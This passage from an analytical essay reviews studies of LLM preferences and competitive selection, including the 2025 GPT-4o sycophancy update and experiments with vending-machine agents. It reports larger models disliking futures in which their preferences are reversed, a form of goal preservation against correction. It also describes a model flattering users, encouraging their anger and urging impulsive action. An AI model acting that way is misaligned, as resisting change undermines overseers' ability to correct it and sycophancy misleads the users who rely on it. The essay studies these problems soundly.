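It is also unclear how much the utilities reveal about final goals. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred instead of watching what they did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

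*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities estimated from the models' stated preferences correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. This shows only that each model has a consistent ranking, and the rankings could still differ between models. The paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context of use, which makes it harder to attribute a single utility function to the model.

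*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied how models chose between real tasks and found that their choices diverged when they could act freely. It also cites work by Buchanan and Foster in which every model was risk-averse in economic decisions, some much more than others. Two paperclip maximisers could both say that they want more paperclips even if one avoids risk and the other gambles, and the difference would show only in their bets.

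One of Mazeika and colleagues' results bears directly on self-modification. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more, especially when the original preference was strong. This looks like the usual instrumental goal of preserving one's final goals, but the models were offered nothing in return for changing. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to accept changes only when they gain from them, so a better test would promise the model more of what it currently prefers if it agreed to change.

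### Pleasing the user

Companies already train deployed models partly on users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. In the relevant stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

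Some expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

So users' approval selected for sycophancy twice, first during training and then before the release. But OpenAI removed the update, which supports Boudry's comparison with domestication, in which a breeder can reject an animal that buyers like. It also shows that a developer may notice the problem only after the release.

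It is less clear whether long-term competition rewards sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user might enjoy flattery at first but switch to a more honest product after getting bad advice. OpenAI's account mentions ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, but gives no figures on whether sycophancy gained or lost customers. There is little evidence that market share itself shapes how models behave.

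A sycophantic model resembles the AGIs of the 2020 hypothesis in that its behaviour leads others to treat it well. But it wins approval without committing itself to anything. It can tell both sides of a quarrel that they are right, so its support is worth little to either. High ratings also do not show that a model values approval for its own sake, since training may only have made agreeable replies more likely.

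### How hyper-competitive are these settings?

None of these settings fully matches the hyper-competitive environment that Miller and colleagues describe, in which equally equipped, uncoordinated AGIs die if they fall slightly behind. The settings differ in what happens to an agent that does badly and in what others can learn about it.

| Setting | Result of doing badly | What can change | What others can see |
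|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | The losing message drops out of training | The model | Messages |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Bankruptcy and replacement | System prompts in the population | Nothing |
| Ying and colleagues | A lost contract | The agent's own instructions | Bids |
| Li and colleagues | Low profit, or closure after ten days of unpaid fees | Only behaviour | Emails, prices and stock |
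| GPT-4o update | Withdrawal by the developer | The model | Replies |

Pilgrim and colleagues' markets come closest to meeting the conditions on survival and equal technology. But an agent's income depends only on its own answers, so it has no rival or ally to influence. The vending machine operators have rivals and trading partners, but each starts with $500 and pays a fee of only $2 a day, so an operator can fall well behind without closing. The operators can also coordinate, as Charlie Downs tried to do.

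Outside the laboratory, developers decide which models to train, sell and withdraw, and not all developers have the same technology. A developer can keep an unpopular model running or retire a popular one. Unlike Miller and colleagues' AGIs, the models don't rewrite their final goals and then let others inspect them.

Researchers could test that last step with existing models, because a system prompt is text that another model can read. They could let the vending machine operators edit their prompts and show them to each other, and then replace the least profitable operators with copies of the others. An operator that added a rule against breaking promises might attract more trade. Its partners would still have to judge whether the model follows its prompt, since different models can respond differently to the same instruction.
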